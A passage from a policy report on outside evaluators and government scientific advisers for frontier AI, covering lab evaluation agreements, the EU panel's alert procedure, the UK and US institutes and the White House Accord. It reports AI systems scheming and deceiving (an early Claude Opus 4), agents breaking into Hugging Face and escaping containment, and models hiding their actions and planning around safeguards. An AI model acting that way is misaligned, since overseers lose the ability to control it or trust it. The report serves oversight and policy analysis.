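| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Internal models and training runs | Not reported | Mainly for OpenAI, with some public findings |

Neither company appears to have committed to responding in writing to its evaluators' findings. If an evaluator reports a danger, managers can carry on without explaining why. The closest equivalent is Apollo's right to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a fact, but this applies only to facts Apollo learned from employees.

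### Secrecy, missing standards and the critics

Critics mainly object that the November agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

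Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams and can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms rest largely on the published terms. Mowshowitz separately argues that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, but he welcomes the assessments as a first step.

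OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The companies also have real secrets to protect, and they worry that an evaluator's employee could take valuable designs to a competitor. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes some precautions against leaks. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename. But outside evaluators give attackers another target. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to models that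 were already public and had later probed its systems. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the best evidence that a company can protect secrets without a veto over publication or a list of approved employees. Access to the design of models remains a hard problem. Anthropic excluded it, but METR might need to understand a new design to judge the danger if that design made a model's reasoning unreadable.

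Money is another constraint. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies give it free access. METR can afford this because donors had promised it about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. Smaller groups may have to choose between charging the companies they assess and doing less work.

Even with employee-level access, evaluators may not have enough time or people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will struggle just to read its documents. The FAA had a similar difficulty overseeing Boeing's representatives.

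### What outside findings have changed

Outside evaluators have led companies to fix particular faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a US government team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The team found them after the product's release, so its work improved the product but did not affect the decision to release it. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses, but they had not verified the repairs.

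Outsiders have also advised on how companies test a model before release. In 2025 METR recommended changes to the experiments OpenAI used to judge the dangers of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. METR later published a summary of its advice and OpenAI's follow-up. Releasing such a model is hard to reverse, so advice on the tests was especially useful beforehand.

Evidence that outside advice changed a release is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) credits outside assessments with informing the company's deployment decisions. Outsiders would need to know what OpenAI had planned before the assessments to measure that influence.

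In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against deploying it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version instead. It reported Apollo's advice in the safety document it published with the model that May.

Apollo's advice may not have been decisive. Anthropic said it had seen similar behaviour at about the same time and had given Apollo this version partly for that reason. It was confident that the released version no longer behaved this way, but it had not repeated exactly the same tests.

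## Scientific advice to governments on AI, 2023–2026

No law required Anthropic to hear Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4 or to publish it. Since 2023, governments have set up AI advisers of their own. Some test models, others review research, and a panel in the European Union can send a formal warning to regulators, who must address it by a deadline. None of these advisers can stop a company from training or releasing a model. They differ in how much they can find out and in what others must do in response to their advice.

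### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can fine a company or require it to withdraw a model from the European market.

On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 experts to a Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office and national authorities (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). EU governments had insisted on national quotas. Each member state gets at most three seats, and at least one if it has a qualified applicant. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

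In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had someone ready to serve on such a panel. He wanted people who had tested advanced models while working outside the companies that develop them, and complained that earlier European expert groups had consisted of generalists.

The European Commission's published list of members partly addresses his concern. It includes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Eleven members are nationals of countries outside the European Economic Area, one fewer than the rules allowed. Most of the 60 members work at universities. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk.

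### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The AI Act establishes the procedure, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the details.

1. The panel must have reason to suspect one of two things, set out in the European Commission's *Article 90*. The model may pose a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or it may meet the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU.
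2. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. They don't have to wait for the AI Office to ask.
3. At least a simple majority of all the members must vote for the alert, which means 31 of the 60.
4. The alert must name a contact at the company and give the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel sends it through a secure channel.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
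6. The AI Office decides whether to demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes. If it plans to do any of these, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. Otherwise it closes the alert.

The second ground in step 1 may be easy for the panel to test. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, or ten trillion trillion. An alert on this ground could lead the Commission to place a model in the stricter category, where the company must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. The first ground requires more judgement because the panel must identify a specific danger, though it needs only "reason to suspect" it. That is a much lighter burden of proof than British MPs wanted to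 place on the pressurised water reactor in 1974.

The deadline is the best feature of the procedure because it prevents the AI Office from leaving a complete alert on file for two years. NISA approved TEPCO's interim report in 2009 without setting a date for the tsunami review, and the review was still unfinished when the tsunami struck in 2011.

The AI Office must decide on an alert, but the regulation doesn't require it to tell the panel why it has closed one, so it has no full duty to respond. The omission is odd, because the same regulation requires the office to give reasons for smaller refusals, when it turns down the panel's request for company documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help.

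### What the panel can see

The panel has no access of its own to models or company records. To get documents, the panel member leading a task, called the rapporteur, must ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand them from the company. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise the request. The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary.

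The procedure could hinder an alert that the AI Office would rather not receive. Members can begin work on an alert by themselves, but the Commission appoints rapporteurs, and only a rapporteur can ask for documents. Only the rapporteur and two colleagues may see those documents. At least 28 other members would have to vote for the alert, relying on what those three felt able to tell them. The panel may do better with evidence that is already public, such as the reports on the Hugging Face attack.

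The pay rules also slightly discourage members from preparing alerts on their own initiative. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation makes no provision for paying members who prepare an alert unasked. The sixty members are busy academics, though they may still do this work unpaid.

It is also unclear whether the public would learn of an alert. The panel's secretariat, staffed by the Commission, must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The rule doesn't mention alerts. They might count as opinions, but the Commission could argue that they don't, and most would contain confidential information anyway. By contrast, American law has made the ACRS's reports on reactor applications public since 1957.

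### Independence and confidentiality

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* reproduces the main rules on independence. Members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models, and may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. Each member publishes a declaration of interests. The implementing regulation adds that, during the two-year term, a member may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect the member's independence.

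The rule is clear about a member's own job but less clear about an employer's contracts. In November 2026, five months after Hobbhahn joined the panel, Apollo signed its agreement to assess OpenAI's models. METR, where Wijk works, has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, though it takes no payment for its evaluations. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had also hired METR and other outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human control. The Commission can exclude a member from a particular task in such cases, and the declarations let outsiders check whether it has. It would be hard to exclude these people altogether, because they are the experienced outside testers that Zenner had asked for.

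The rules focus on ties to companies, but experts can have other commitments. Nicolas Moës, the panel's vice-chair, runs The Future Society, a nonprofit that joined two other groups in an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the AI Act in full, with fines and withdrawals if necessary. A company that received an alert would probably cite this connection.

Members have better protection from dismissal than most American advisers. The Commission may end the membership of an expert who resigns or who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no general right to remove someone for unwelcome advice. However, the Commission decides on renewals, so members have no protection when their terms end. Former members can take jobs at AI companies without a waiting period.

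The confidentiality rules constrain members more than the independence rules do. Members may not reveal confidential information from their work, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who does. If the AI Office closed an alert based on a company's internal records, the members who knew the evidence could not discuss it in public. Primack and von Hippel thought this kind of restriction made private advice easy to ignore.

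### Has the panel sent an alert?

The Commission had announced no alert by 25 November 2026, but the panel may have sent one, because the rules don't clearly require publication. The panel's power to send alerts took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The panel has had some effect by less formal means. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to discuss recent incidents in which companies lost control of models, whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for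 information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached its containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The panel may have put this on the list, since it was one of the subjects of the October meeting. But the Commission might well have asked anyway, because the dismissals at OpenAI had drawn attention to the same issue that month.

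The panel contributed questions that a company has a legal duty to answer. METR's investigators at OpenAI had to accept the company's choice of dates and exclude earlier incidents during training, whereas the AI Office has asked about all of the incidents. What the AI Office does with the answers will be a better test of the panel's influence. In late November, the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects.

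### The British and American institutes

In November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced AI. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both are government bodies whose staff test models themselves, whereas the EU's panel has no laboratory.

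Neither institute can require a company to submit a model for testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test major models before and after release, and both companies have similar arrangements with the British one. The companies still decide whether and when to release their models.

There is reasonable evidence that the tests have improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that both institutes had tested versions of the filters that block dangerous requests to its models, including Claude Opus 4, before release. It said that when the testers found a general method of getting past the filters, it redesigned them instead of fixing a single weakness. OpenAI wrote that the British team sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which are unlikely to publish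 the findings they ignored. No published case appears to show either institute stopping a release.

Companies have also released models without waiting for the institutes. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and told Time magazine that it had given the British institute access only afterwards. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a 2024 promise on safety testing, but Google denied this. The institutes have even less influence over foreign developers. When CAISI examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, anyone could already download them. CAISI found them much easier to hijack with malicious instructions than American models. The finding could help customers choose a model, but it came too late to affect the release.

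Advice can also help people other than the developer. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, in 2026 the British institute published tests of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model within six days, and the government then wrote to business leaders about the danger. No EU body matched that speed. In an analysis summarised in the newsletter, Farrell pointed out that the British approach depends on companies' goodwill, while the AI Act gives the AI Office a legal basis for some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic plans to offer it in the EU. Farrell recommended combining British technical skill with European legal power.

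The condition that a model be offered in the EU may make it harder to establish the AI Office's authority over models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI research model most involved in the Hugging Face attack.

Government testers can also cause accidents. In the summer of 2026, the British institute's tests led to unsanctioned actions on the live internet. A public body that runs dangerous experiments needs outside scrutiny for the same reason companies do, and the AEC's reactor laboratories were in the same position in 1947. The British government has nonetheless increased its support for the institute. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* lists £120 million for it in a Budget package on AI.

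American officials have relied on non-binding guidance. According to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's newsletter *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for dealing with incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of CAISI. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

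### Advice without a decision

The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts review the published research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and which precautions seem to work. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about policy to accept it as a common account of the evidence but also allows them to welcome it without acting on it.

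In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* gives the panel's definition of loss of control: people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said that researchers had long named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue the goal, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three had been present together in a real system that summer.

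The brief's conclusion was sharper than is usual for international panels. The experts wrote that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do, so safeguards might fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. People eventually stopped the attack, but that gave no assurance that they could stop the next one.

The brief gives the same totals of agents and messages as METR's report. The UN panel apparently had no better access to the evidence than other readers of that report, so it could add judgement but few new facts.

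dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, strongly supported the brief. On the same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human control and that the world needed an independent supervisory body. Diplomats must have negotiated that text beforehand, so the brief can't have been its main cause, though the attack itself may have helped. The EU backed the idea, but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes Washington's opposition to international regulation.

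Bengio also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. He is an eminent choice for each post, but when three advisory bodies share a leading member, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

### Auditors under the White House Accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean advanced AI. The Associated Press and others reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". In early October he named Jay Clayton to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which soon called on companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

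These arrangements look much like those for company accounts. After the Enron scandal, Congress required every listed American company to have a committee of independent directors that hires the outside auditor. It also created a national board to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The Accord includes the committee and the auditor but not the inspections or the penalties. If an auditor finds that a model is dangerous, the company's own managers and directors still decide what to do.

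| Adviser | Access to unreleased models | Who decides | What the decision-maker owes the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | None directly, but can ask the AI Office to demand documents | AI Office | A decision on an alert within two weeks, without reasons |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with the company | The company | Nothing in law |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement with the company | The company | Nothing in law |
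| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | None | Nobody in particular | Nothing |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Under the company's voluntary promise | The company | Nothing in law |

US states have started to add legal duties. Illinois has an audit law for frontier developers, and California has provided for a registry of AI auditors. A compulsory audit lets an outsider examine a company without its invitation, a power that neither the British nor the American institute has. A registry can give the state some say over who counts as an auditor, so that a company isn't free to hire whoever is most agreeable. Neither measure makes the auditor's opinion binding, so the effect on a release depends on whether officials can act on a bad report and have anyone able to understand it.

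State rules on AI may affect what companies do outside the state. At a conference beside the UN General Assembly in September, State Senator Jerry McNerney defended another California measure, SB 813, along with the EU's rules. According to El Cronista's *UN*, supporters of such laws argue that training a frontier model costs so much that companies won't build a separate one for each jurisdiction, and will follow the strictest standard everywhere. This is plausible for training but less so for release, because a company can delay a product in one market while selling it in others.

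Anthropic has reportedly also drafted a federal bill. A national law could save companies from following fifty sets of state rules, but it could also replace stronger state requirements with weaker ones. Much would depend on who appoints and pays the auditors, and on whether a regulator has to respond to their findings. It is awkward for a company to draft these provisions when they would govern audits of its own models.

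### The case for industry expertise

A good argument for letting companies help write these rules, and for hiring people they have trained, is that very few people understand how to train or test a frontier model, and most of them work for a handful of companies or used to. A regulator that excluded them all would know too little to ask useful questions, as the FAA found with Boeing's flight management system. The British institute has recruited senior researchers from AI companies, and the EU's panel includes former OpenAI employees such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton. Both have criticised aspects of the industry since leaving, so working for a company doesn't commit a person to its views.

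The objection applies even if everyone is honest. People who learned the subject in the same few laboratories may share the industry's assumptions, much as reactor engineers did. Testers who need a company's permission also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Wijk and his colleagues admitted that this concern had influenced some of their drafting at OpenAI, even though no contract fee was at stake.

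The AI Office has tried to set standards for outside evaluators of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence they should have. Such standards can rule out the worst conflicts of interest, but they can't create a large supply of experts with no connection to the industry.

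Governments can reduce their dependence by checking more for themselves. In an open letter, The Future Society and its allies object that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about their own models. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and its test results. Japan's nuclear regulator had no such check when it broadly accepted Chubu Electric's false earthquake data.
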